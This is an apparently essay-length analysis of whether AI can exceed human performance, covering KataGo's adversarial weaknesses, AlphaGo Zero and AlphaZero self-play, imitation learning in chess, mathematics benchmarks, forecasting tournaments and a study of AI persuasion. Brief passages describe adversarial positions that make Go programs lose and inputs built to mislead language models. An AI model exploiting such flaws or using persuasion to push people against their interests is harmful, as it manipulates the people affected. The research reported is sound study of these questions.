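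Some known flaws are easy to fix. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* notes that the program ELF OpenGo often mishandled ladders, a chasing pattern that beginners learn early. KataGo's developers added a separate calculation for ladders, but this kind of fix works only for a flaw that somebody has found and can describe exactly.

Finding flaws may come to take less work. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that looks for situations a program handles badly and does not require training an attacker. Wang and colleagues built a Go position by hand in which Black has a simple winning strategy, and KataGo, playing Black against itself, lost 40% of the time. But a real opponent would still have to get KataGo into that position, which is harder than finding such a position.

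The Financial Times, as quoted by the American Go Association, says that most widely used AI systems, including ChatGPT, share the weakness. The Go experiments did not test such systems. Tseng and colleagues cite separate research in which language models and image classifiers failed badly on inputs designed to mislead them. That is better evidence for a general problem than the Go results alone, although the language models and classifiers were not far above human level to begin with.

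## What training a machine needs to pass human level

Self-play made KataGo stronger than any person, though it may also have left the program with its weakness against rings. Whether the reach claim holds for other tasks depends on which of them allow training that works as well as self-play did for KataGo.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against itself. DeepMind dropped the first stage for its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which was given only the rules and started with random moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it learned.

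AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that takes a position, gives each possible move a probability, and estimates who will win. Training repeats four steps:

1. In each position, the program looks ahead, using the network to decide which lines to explore. This search produces new probabilities for the moves, usually better than the network's own.
2. The program chooses moves for both sides from the search's probabilities until the game ends and the rules determine a winner.
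3. Training adjusts the network to bring its probabilities closer to the search's and its estimates closer to the real results.
4. The adjusted network guides the search in the next games, which makes the search stronger too.

Let p be the network's probabilities, π the search's, v the predicted result and z the real one, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training makes this quantity as small as possible, along with a penalty that keeps the network from fitting its data too closely:

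(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ, summed over the moves a.

The first term is a squared error, like the Brier score. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the search's.

AlphaGo Zero's network never needs a teacher who plays better than the program, because searching ahead already produces better moves than the network's first guess. In DeepMind's tests, the final AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search. Its network alone was rated only 3,055, below the 3,739 of the earlier AlphaGo version that beat Lee.

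After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100–0.

### Human games as training material

Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict moves from human games on the Go server KGS. It played better at first, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. The second network still predicted professionals' moves better, so finding good moves had become a different skill from predicting human ones.

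The comparison is fairly clean because the two networks had the same design. But the human games were a fixed collection, while self-play kept producing new games at a higher level, and this constant supply may explain part of the advantage.

A program that starts from human games can still pass human level if it goes on to learn from its own games. AlphaGo Master used almost the same method as AlphaGo Zero but also learned from human games, and it beat top professionals 60–0 online. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, then beat Master 89–11. Master was already far stronger than any person, so if human games limited it at all, they did so only well above human level.

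### The conditions for self-play

DeepMind next applied the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, under the name AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero passed the chess engine Stockfish after four hours of training and the leading shogi program after less than two. In 100 games against Stockfish, it won 28 and drew the rest. Scientific American's *“Superhuman” AI Triumphs Playing the Toughest Board Games* describes a longer match in 2018, in which AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost six. That score put it about 50 rating points ahead of Stockfish, half its lead in the first match, but people already had almost no chance of beating Stockfish.

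AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, but AlphaZero made up for the difference by choosing better positions to examine. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that machines win at chess through speed, although AlphaZero still examined far more positions a second than any person can. Speed also mattered in training. AlphaZero played about 60 million games against itself, which would take a person more than 20,000 years at eight one-hour games a day.

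Four features of these games made such training possible. Exact rules let the program work out what position follows each move. Simulating a game takes little computing power, although DeepMind still used 5,000 specialised processors to produce the training games. Every game ends in a clear result. The opponent improves along with the learner, which keeps the games close.

The last feature matters because a learner gets little information from one-sided games. If the learner wins with probability p, and a win counts 1 and a loss 0, the variance of the result is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 in an even game but about 0.01 for a learner who wins one game in a hundred. A beginner who plays a champion loses whatever they try, so the results hardly help to tell good moves from bad ones. Wang and colleagues started their attacker against weak versions of KataGo for the same reason.

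In a commentary quoted in Scientific American, Murray Campbell of IBM calls board games a logical place to start because players can see all the information. But programs can also learn by self-play without full information, as those for poker and Stratego did.

The table gives a rough judgement of how far other tasks share the four features.

| Task | Exact rules | Cheap attempts | Clear result | Difficulty that rises with the learner |
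|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proofs that a computer can check | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with a supply of suitable problems |
| Programming contests | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the tests are good | Only with a supply of suitable problems |
| Protein structure | No | No, each new example takes laboratory work | Yes | No |
| Driving | No | No, mistakes hurt people | Partly | No |
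| Forecasting elections | No | No | Yes, but late | No |

AlphaZero is good evidence that one method can work in several games with these features, but it is no evidence that skill at one game carries over to another. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* points out that a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well.

### Can a program outplay the people it imitates?

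Large language models first learn to predict text, most of it written by people. In his column *AI super-intelligent to play Go, and math?*, Varoquaux (2025) argues that it will be hard for a system trained by imitation to surpass its creators. This is plausible, but imitation does not strictly limit a system to the level of the best person it imitates.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained three programs on games selected from about a billion on Lichess, capping the players' ratings at 1000 for the first program, 1300 for the second and 1500 for the third. Each program learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given the board or the rules.

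A program that copies its sources exactly cannot do better than the best of them. If it chooses each move as often as they do, its average result is the average of theirs. Zhang and colleagues prove this for sources that all face the same positions equally often.

The program can do better if it favours the most popular move instead of copying the proportions in which people play each move. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours that move. At temperature τ, it chooses a move with probability proportional to p^(1/τ), where p is the move's predicted probability. If 40% of players find the best move in a position and the rest split evenly between two worse ones, a program that predicts these proportions correctly will play the best move 40% of the time at τ = 1 and more often at lower temperatures.

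| Temperature | How often the program plays the best move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 47% |
| 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.001 | Practically always |

At a very low temperature, the program in effect takes a vote among all the players it learned from.

At temperature 0.001, the programs trained on games by players rated below 1000 and below 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The lower of the paper's figures for the first program is about 1450, which implies an expected score of 93% against a player rated 1000. The ratings are indirect, because the programs played only against Stockfish at reduced strength, which Zhang and colleagues had rated through games against other programs.

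The gain came mostly from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the first program's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per position on average, but by more than five in some. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder, and a vote among them removes blunders that the other players would not have made.

The third program, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that the difference between a 1500 player and a 2000 player involves more than random errors. Players rated 1500 may make the same mistakes as each other, and a vote among them would not correct those mistakes. As support, the researchers found that stronger players' choices varied less, although they could measure this only in common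 positions, mainly openings and endgames.

None of the three programs got much beyond 1500, and another possible explanation is that a small network could not play better than that without seeing the board. Training a larger network on the same games would help distinguish between the two explanations.

Zhang and colleagues also warn that removing errors is not evidence that a program can find solutions that human experts can't. They showed that a program can outperform the players it imitates, but those players were casual players.

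### Other ways to learn from many sources

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways an imitator can outperform its sources. It can average out their errors, as in the chess experiment. It can rely on each source where that source knows most, for example on lawyers for law. Or it can combine facts that no single source has put together.

They tested all three with invented facts about fictional people and places, so that the model could not already know the answers. In the first test, 100 simulated experts each knew only 20% of the facts and gave false answers for the rest. The model still answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The false answers were scattered, so the right answer could be the most common even if only a minority gave it, as in a vote between many chess moves. The simulated experts' errors were independent by design,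 unlike those of many real experts.

Abreu and colleagues show that the second way requires sources to write more about what they know than about what they don't. The third way comes closest to discovery. If one source knows which town a person was born in and another knows which country that town is in, the model may name the person's country of birth even though neither source could. But both facts were already in the training data, and the experiments did not test whether imitation can produce knowledge that the sources lack entirely.

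Imitation can also produce a stronger player when the teacher is better. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025) describes a network that Ruoss and colleagues trained on 15 billion evaluations of chess moves from Stockfish, an engine that was already much better than people. The network reached a grandmaster-level rating against people online.

Imitation also has its own irreducible error. *Chessformer* (2026) presents Maia-3, which predicts the move a person of a given rating will play. It improved on the previous best accuracy by only 1.2%, with the largest gains for very strong players. Weak players are inconsistent, so even a perfect model could not predict them well. A model can therefore contain a good deal of knowledge about chess and still score modestly at imitating people.

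### Mathematics and programming

Mathematics resembles a game if a computer can check the answer. In DeepMind's AlphaProof, as Varoquaux describes it, a language model proposes steps in a proof, a separate program accepts only valid ones, and the model learns from its successes. In July 2024, AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

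Theorem proving lacks the fourth feature of self-play, an opponent that adjusts the difficulty for the learner. A learner that attempts a very hard theorem fails every time and learns nothing, so developers have to supply problems that it can sometimes solve, or a method for generating them.

A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a general-purpose model had solved five of the olympiad's six problems, enough for a gold medal, though a few students solved all six. That September, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams, while the best student team solved 11. These are strong results, but the competitors were students under time pressure, not the world's best mathematicians and programmers.

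FrontierMath is a set of harder problems that mathematicians wrote for the research group Epoch AI. Problems in its top level, Tier 4, take most mathematicians several weeks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). The best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025. In September 2026, SiliconANGLE reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship language model, had solved 50 out of 50 problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) instead gives 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, which is the better figure because Epoch had replaced the original set in June.

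Epoch addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems across all tiers. An automatic check is only as reliable as the answer it checks against, so a learner rewarded for matching wrong answers would learn mistakes. Chess avoids this problem because its rules determine who wins.

FrontierMath also cannot show that a model is better than all mathematicians, since the people who wrote the problems knew the answers. A score near 100% shows that one model can match specialists in many fields and probably work much faster. No single mathematician could do this, but the headroom claim compares models with the best people on each problem.

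Open problems are a better test of whether machines can go beyond people. oliviahelens mentions OpenAI's announcement that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Like a winning move that no grandmaster saw, a checked proof that experts had failed to find shows there was room to go beyond human performance on that problem. It is weaker evidence about the average open problem, because laboratories have every reason to publicise successes and keep quiet about failures.

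Some programming contests have no known best answer, which makes them more like chess. In AtCoder's heuristic contests, competitors write programs for problems such as planning efficient routes, and better plans score more points. At the world finals in July 2025, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak finished first after ten hours, and OpenAI's program finished second. The Japanese company Sakana AI reported that its own agent won an ordinary AtCoder heuristic contest that December, but against different competitors, so the win does not show that the agent would have beaten Dębiak. Rapid scoring favours machines here, as in games, because a program can test many versions of a plan while a person is still writing one.

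### Did AlphaFold pass a human limit?

Proteins are chains of small molecules that fold into complicated shapes, and DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of those molecules. oliviahelens writes that people had plateaued at about 40% accuracy before AlphaFold reached about 90%.

Those figures resemble results from CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how much of the predicted chain lies close to its true position, not the percentage of proteins predicted correctly. For about a decade, the winning teams scored around 40 on the hardest proteins. In 2020 the second version of AlphaFold scored 87 on the hardest proteins and had a median of about 92 overall.

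The earlier scores came from other teams that also used computer programs, sometimes with experts adjusting the predictions, so calling those scores a human plateau is misleading. No one predicts a protein's structure accurately in their head. CASP compared one machine with other machines and with human-machine teams, so it did not measure a gap in capability between people and machines.

AlphaFold's success still shows that the best methods people had built before it were far below the best possible, although their scores had stopped rising for years. A plateau in human results can therefore mean that researchers are missing a method, not that they are near a limit. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly count AlphaFold among the tools people have invented.

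Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaFold could not produce its own examples by self-play, so it relied on more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over decades. These data recorded facts about proteins rather than people's guesses, so human skill at predicting structures did not limit what it could learn. A task that is hard to simulate may still allow this kind of training if the measurements already exist.

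### Language models at the chessboard

General-purpose models play chess far worse than engines do, but they have improved quickly. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested the stronger models of 2025 mainly against an engine set to ratings between 250 and 750, a beginner's level. In that year's Kaggle tournament for language models, OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final. The BBC's *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament* quotes Hikaru Nakamura as saying Grok made many mistakes.

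*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reported in February 2026 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led Kaggle's chess rankings. Kaggle had also added poker and Werewolf, a game of bluffing in conversation. The models in these rankings play one another, so the rankings show which is best but not how any compares with people.

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) compare language models with people in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*. They had each model play 32 games against eight engines of different strengths, then converted the results to Lichess ratings.

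| Player | Lichess rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| Median international master | 2560 |
| QUEEN, a model trained for chess | 2697 |
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |

By the rating formula, a median grandmaster would score about 95% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. With so few games, each model's rating could easily be wrong by 100 points, but an error that size would not close a gap of more than 500. The grandmasters' ratings also come from blitz, where they have only a few minutes per game.

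QUEEN comes close to the median grandmaster, but it is weak evidence about what language models can do alone, because Bhaskar and colleagues connected a small language model to one of Leela's networks. They trained it in rounds similar to AlphaGo Zero's. The model analysed the positions after its best candidate moves, a second language model combined the analyses into one explanation, and the researchers trained the first model to produce this improved explanation directly. They used Stockfish to check the moves during training.

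An early version of the language model QUEEN had a chess rating of 1782. Without the network from the chess engine Leela, its rating dropped to 514, the same nominal figure that another model received for losing all 32 games. Most of QUEEN's chess knowledge therefore seems to come from Leela, although it does not simply copy the engine's moves. It chose a different move in 54% of positions with several good options. QUEEN shows that developers can add a narrow skill to a language model when a superhuman program already exists to supply it.

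GPT-6 Astra has a near-perfect score on FrontierMath Tier 4 but plays chess no better than a good amateur. An independent ranking, chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, puts it at 1996 after 61 games, with a 95% range of 1895 to 2096. In those games, a model can retry after an illegal move but loses if it makes a second one.

This gap between mathematics and chess is larger than most people would expect in a person, and it probably reflects what developers trained for. The BBC reports that Elon Musk said xAI had "spent almost no effort on chess", and a laboratory gains little from teaching a language model to play chess when Stockfish is free. A low rating is therefore poor evidence of a limit on general-purpose models. It does show that great skill in one area does not automatically bring great skill in another, even when careful reasoning helps in both.

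### Games that nobody has practised

ARC-AGI-3 directly tests whether a model can cope with an unfamiliar task. It consists of small computer games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan effective actions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says people can solve all of the games. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%.

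In *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, Buntz (2026) reports that on the same day in September, Astra scored 62.7% with the test's standard software, which treats all companies' models alike, and 99.9% with an adapter specific to OpenAI. The adapter manages context, the record of earlier events that the model can consult as it plays.

The 62.7% is fairer for comparing Astra with other models, because they were all tested under the same conditions. The 99.9% is better evidence of what developers can now build, because it includes the software around the model, just as a chess engine's rating includes its search as well as its network. Since that software made a difference of 37 points, a low score on such a test may reflect poor record-keeping more than poor reasoning. People playing an unfamiliar game can remember what they tried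 a minute ago without extra tools.

Astra's results are stronger evidence that skill carries over from one game to another than anything from AlphaZero, whose chess network could not play Go. They do not show that a machine can surpass people on unfamiliar tasks, because people already solve every game and the score stops at 100%. To test that, the organisers would need unfamiliar games in which good players' scores differ widely and nobody reaches the maximum.

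The games in ARC-AGI-3 also keep some of the features that made self-play work. Each has fixed rules, responds immediately to every action and takes almost no resources to explore. A model that learns such a game quickly might learn much more slowly in a new job, where one attempt can take months and the result may never be clear.

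## Forecasting and persuasion: a prediction put to the test

Forecasting an election and talking someone into a decision lack most of the features that made self-play work in chess and Go. Narayanan and Kapoor made a prediction about these two tasks in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They write that they tried to make predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology.

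### What would prove the prediction wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly teams of humans and especially teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". Their reason is that both tasks have irreducible error. Astral Codex Ten quotes the prediction in full.

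The prediction has no deadline and doesn't define "meaningfully". A program would prove the forecasting half wrong if, on many geopolitical questions, it beat a team of trained forecasters using simple tools. The margin would have to be too large to blame on luck. It would also have to be large enough to change decisions, because with enough questions organisers could detect a lead too small for anyone to care about.

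The persuasion half of the prediction would be wrong if an AI talked people into choices that left them worse off, and did so clearly more often than trained persuaders could.

### ForecastBench

ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares forecasting programs with superforecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several programs were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best program, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several language models, and has another model combine them.

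If Cassi's program were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For the programs from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure is between 14% and 16%. These results don't show a difference in accuracy, though one may still exist. The programs' margins of error overlap a good deal, and the institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

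The comparison also relies on superforecasters' predictions from 2024, when the institute last collected them. The institute therefore has to estimate how superforecasters would have done on later questions, and it warns that this estimate gets less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would allow a direct comparison.

ForecastBench has two kinds of questions. Dataset questions ask how a series of numbers will change, such as a share price or a count of violent incidents. Seventeen programs were ahead of the superforecasters in a preliminary ranking on these questions. But doing well on them mostly takes looking up a lot of data and working out how often something has happened before, which programs do easily. Market questions come from forecasting sites and from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. They often concern one-off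 events and are closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. Cassi's program ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions too, which no AI had done before.

### Teams of professionals against teams of bots

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a test, FutureEval, that fits the wording of the prediction better because it compares teams. Programs and selected human forecasters, called Pros, predict future events, so nobody can train on the answers. When Metaculus (2026) announced the test in February, it projected that AI would overtake the Pros by mid-2027.

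The score for a contest between two teams depends on the probability that each gave to what actually happened. On a yes-or-no question it is

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability).

If the Pros gave an event a 60% chance and the bots gave it 50%, and the event happened, the bots score 100 × ln(0.5/0.6), or about −18. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well.

The Metaculus engineer Ben Wilson reported the spring results in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), whose title states the main finding. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) followed in December and lists the scores for six seasons.

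| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The Pros' lead over the bots had practically disappeared by 2026. But it had doubled between late 2024 and mid-2025, even though the language models behind the bots were improving, so the score can change a lot for reasons other than the bots' skill.

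Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer result. This implies a standard error of about three points, so the summer score is consistent with a true lead of about six points for either side. A six-point lead would mean giving about 6% more probability to what happened, for example 53% instead of 50%.

The summer result also depends on which bots were in the team. The ten best matched ten Pros, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1. When Wilson ranked people and bots individually, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the previous season. This is decent evidence that the best individual Pros were still ahead, because with so many bots in the ranking, a lucky one had a good chance of coming first.

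### The Metaculus Cup

People and programs also compete in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with about fifty questions. In spring 2026 people came first and second, and a program from the company Preseen came third. Astral Codex Ten reported in July that Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a program winning the summer Cup at 15%, and of one winning before 2030 at 95%.

A bot won the summer Cup on 5 September. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other bots came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat bots from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

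The Cup is weaker evidence than the team contest. Luck matters a great deal with fifty questions and hundreds of entrants. When Alexander checked the summer standings partway through, Preseen's bot, third in spring, was around 40th, and only two people and two programs from the spring top ten were in the top ten again. The entrants also may not be the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, calls such results closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head contests.

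The scoring also rewards diligence. Entrants earn more points the longer their forecasts stay close to the truth, so a person who misses a week of news falls behind, while a bot can check the news every day. For one question, Preseen's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters to learn the Pope's travel plans.

Diligence also explains some of the money that bots have made. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Reaching about 55,000 times the original stake does not require extraordinary foresight, because about 220 bets in a row that each increased the total by 5% on average would be enough. Alexander notes that a bot can bet on hundreds of markets a week, while a person may need hours to study one. The developer told him that he could not repeat the result because his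 AI had already made the easy profits. Other developers probably lost their stakes and did not report it.

### Why a tie fits both views

If people are close to the limit in forecasting, AI should catch up with them and then level off, perhaps slightly ahead. If they are not, AI should catch up and keep improving. The results up to summer 2026 fit both views, because under either one AI and people would be about level for a while. A steadily widening AI lead would count against Narayanan and Kapoor, and a long plateau near the level of the best people would count in their favour.

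Alexander expected in July 2026 that a year would give a good idea of the answer and two years would settle it. By his own figures, it could take longer. On the Metaculus scale he uses, the best programs were at about 31 in July and were gaining 0.9 points a month, while the Pros were at about 36. He puts the world's best team at 40 to 50. At that rate, AI would be at about 42 after a year and 53 after two. Two years would therefore be enough to reveal a plateau at the level of the Pros, but barely enough for the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise, which is with the best team.

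The people in these contests may also have better tools than the prediction allows. Telling the Future says that top forecasters already use AI to find information and add to their analysis. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the startup Mantic, treats his company's AI as another professional helping him. If AI ties with people who use AI, it could still be ahead of people with only simple tools.

Bots have some obvious room to improve. They sometimes can't open web pages that people can read, and they are sometimes too confident in their reasoning. Developers can also train bots in a way that people can't be trained. They can give a bot only the information available at some past date, have it forecast events whose outcomes they know, then change its instructions, wipe its memory and try again. This gives forecasting some of the easily repeated practice that self-play provides in Go, as long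 as the language model has not already learned the outcomes from its training data.

### Questions that tournaments leave out

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight essay that the easier a task is to measure, the less it tends to resemble real professional work. Forecasting tournaments are open to this objection because they need questions with clear answers that arrive within months. The summer Cup covered four months, while many institutions care about outcomes years away.

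Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists several kinds of forecast that AI has not yet been shown to do well. One is the conditional forecast, which says how likely one event is if another happens, such as a market crash if the Democrats win an election. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional forecasts about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions.

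Decision makers often want to know whether one event would cause another, which is even harder to forecast. For example, a bad economy might help the Democrats win and then last into the following year, even though their victory didn't cause it. The institute is studying such forecasts with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes, which nobody can do with a real election.

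The same essay describes one area where forecasters seem to be well short of the limit. The best human forecasters and the best programs have both underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. Chance alone should produce errors in both directions, and a forecaster who had adjusted for the underestimation would have scored better. But some experts see the repeated underestimates as a single large error, because progress in different areas of AI tends to speed up or slow down together.

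### What Reeves's study says about headroom

If the contests cannot yet show how much it is possible to improve on the best people, older evidence may help. In a 2010 comparison, Reeves and his co-authors found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by about 3% in sport and 6% for box-office revenue. These figures are reductions in root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error.

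Astral Codex Ten argues that such figures look small mainly because of what the study compares. In sport, a model that used only which team was playing at home did worst. Adding the teams' win-loss records improved on it by 0.8 percentage points, and the market improved on that by another 0.4, half the gain from knowing how good the two teams were. For films, the simple model already included how many screens would show a film and how often people had searched for it online.

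To check whether evenly matched teams explained the small gap, Reeves and his co-authors repeated the analysis for American football games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record, which made up 37% of the data. The typical error was now 15.1 points for the most basic model, 13.5 for the model that used teams' records, and 13.0 for the best market. The market was still less than 4% better than the model that used records.

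Alexander replies that geopolitics must be more predictable than sport. In the sports data, the markets' Brier score was 0.04 better than that of someone who always says 50%, while the Pros on Metaculus are 0.13 better. The sports figure is therefore no upper limit for other subjects, but the Pros' figure is little evidence of how much better a forecaster could do. A large advantage over guessing can mean that many of the questions are easy. Suppose every event on a list has a true probability of either 10% or 90%, and a forecaster knows which. That forecaster scores 0.16 better than someone who always says 50%, and nobody could do better.

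In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times, superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Anyone who took the ordinary forecasters' results as the human limit would have underestimated how far ahead people can predict with that reliability by a factor of five. The study cannot show whether the superforecasters had reached the limit themselves.

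### Alexander's three estimates

Alexander puts the chance that AI will far surpass the best forecasters at about 70%. To estimate how far, he uses a scale on which an average person scores 0, the Pros 35 and perfect foresight about 100. He then makes three guesses, which he calls anchors, about the highest score AI could reach. Each assumes that the step from the best people to the best possible AI is as large as some step already taken elsewhere.

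Alexander estimates the best possible AI's forecasting score in three ways. One uses the improvement from a simple model to a prediction market in Reeves's study, another uses the improvement from ordinary superforecasters to Samotsvety, a team of especially successful ones, and the last uses machines' lead over people at chess. Alexander calculates that if a market gives a 50% chance to an event that is going to happen, the best possible AI would on average give it 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on the estimate.

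A move from 50% to 54% sounds trivial, but as an average it can conceal much larger differences. Suppose the market says 50% about a large number of events. The AI sorts them into two equal groups, gives one group 64% and the other 36%, and is right about both. Of the events that happen, 64% come from the first group and 36% from the second, so the AI's average forecast for them is

0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36 = 0.54.

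An AI that disagreed with the market by 14 points on every question would therefore fit Alexander's lowest estimate. A contract that costs 50 cents would be worth 64 cents in one group and 36 in the other, so a trader could profit from knowing which group it was in. The table gives the same calculation for all three estimates. The last column uses Metaculus's formula for contests between two teams.

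| Basis of the estimate | Highest possible score | Average forecast for events that happen | Forecasts for the two groups | AI's lead over the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reeves's study | 56 | 54% | 64% and 36% | 4 points |
| Samotsvety | 65 | 56% | 67% and 33% | 6 points |
| Chess | 85 | 62% | 74% and 26% | 12 points |

If the Pros are about as good as such a market, a 12-point lead would be clear after one season of FutureEval, because the standard error was recently about three points. A four-point lead would take two or three seasons to detect, so the bots could reach Alexander's lowest estimate and still seem roughly level with the Pros for a while.

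Alexander admits that the estimates are rough, and describes some of the scale as napkin maths that relied increasingly on AI. Samotsvety's published record suggests a score of 50, but a reviewer told him that 40 would be more realistic. A score of 50 puts the team 15 points above the Pros, and adding another 15 gives Alexander's 65. If the team's score is 40, the same method gives 45.

### Do pawns convert into forecasting skill?

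Alexander's highest estimate assumes that top chess players are about three pawns short of perfect play, which he says is about three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He then treats Samotsvety as the champion and the Pros as average grandmasters, and triples the difference between them.

Some of Alexander's readers objected that chess programs can train on millions of games and forecasting programs cannot. He answers that this affects how easily developers can build such an AI, not how far people are from the limit. He is right about that, but the conversion has other problems.

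The figures for chess are doubtful. Kaufman estimates from handicap games that a pawn is worth about 200 rating points, so three pawns are worth about 600. That is about twice the 290-point difference between Carlsen, at 2839, and a grandmaster rated 2550.

The figures for forecasting are even less certain. If Samotsvety scores 40, it is five points above the Pros, and adding three times that gap to its own score gives a limit of 55. If it scores 50, the same calculation gives 95. The method can also produce an impossible limit. If Samotsvety scores 50 and we use five pawns, the AI model Fable's upper estimate for chess, the limit for forecasting would be 125, well above the score for perfect foresight.

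The main problem is that forecasting has no equivalent of a game, and better figures would not solve that. A chess rating predicts the result of one game, so a difference of 600 points has a fixed meaning. In forecasting, the chance that the better side wins depends on how many questions the organisers ask. For example, a forecaster who knows that events have a 60% chance beats someone who always says 50% by an average of 0.01 in Brier score.

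| Questions in the contest | Better forecaster's chance of winning | Equivalent lead in chess rating | In pawns, at 200 points each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 76% | 205 | 1 |
| 340 | 97% | 600 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 1,280 | 6 |

The same small forecasting advantage can be worth one pawn, three or six, depending on how many forecasts count as one game of chess, and any choice of that number would be arbitrary.

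Chess handicaps also measure how well a machine can lead people into mistakes, but a forecaster has no opponent to mislead. Chess is still loosely relevant because it shows that people can study a subject for centuries and remain far from the limit.

A time handicap would be easier to interpret. Organisers could make the AI submit its forecasts a week or a month before the human team, then find the delay at which the two are equally accurate. This would measure the AI's lead in days. Mellers and colleagues compared superforecasters with ordinary forecasters in much the same way.

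### Persuasion by text

The evidence that AI outperforms people is much clearer for persuasion, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, in which 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

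Hackenburg and colleagues held a persuasion tournament with 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the best tenth to compete against AI. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the proposals and had about eight hours of paid preparation. A third group consisted of professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations. The best in each group could win up to £1,000.

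| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
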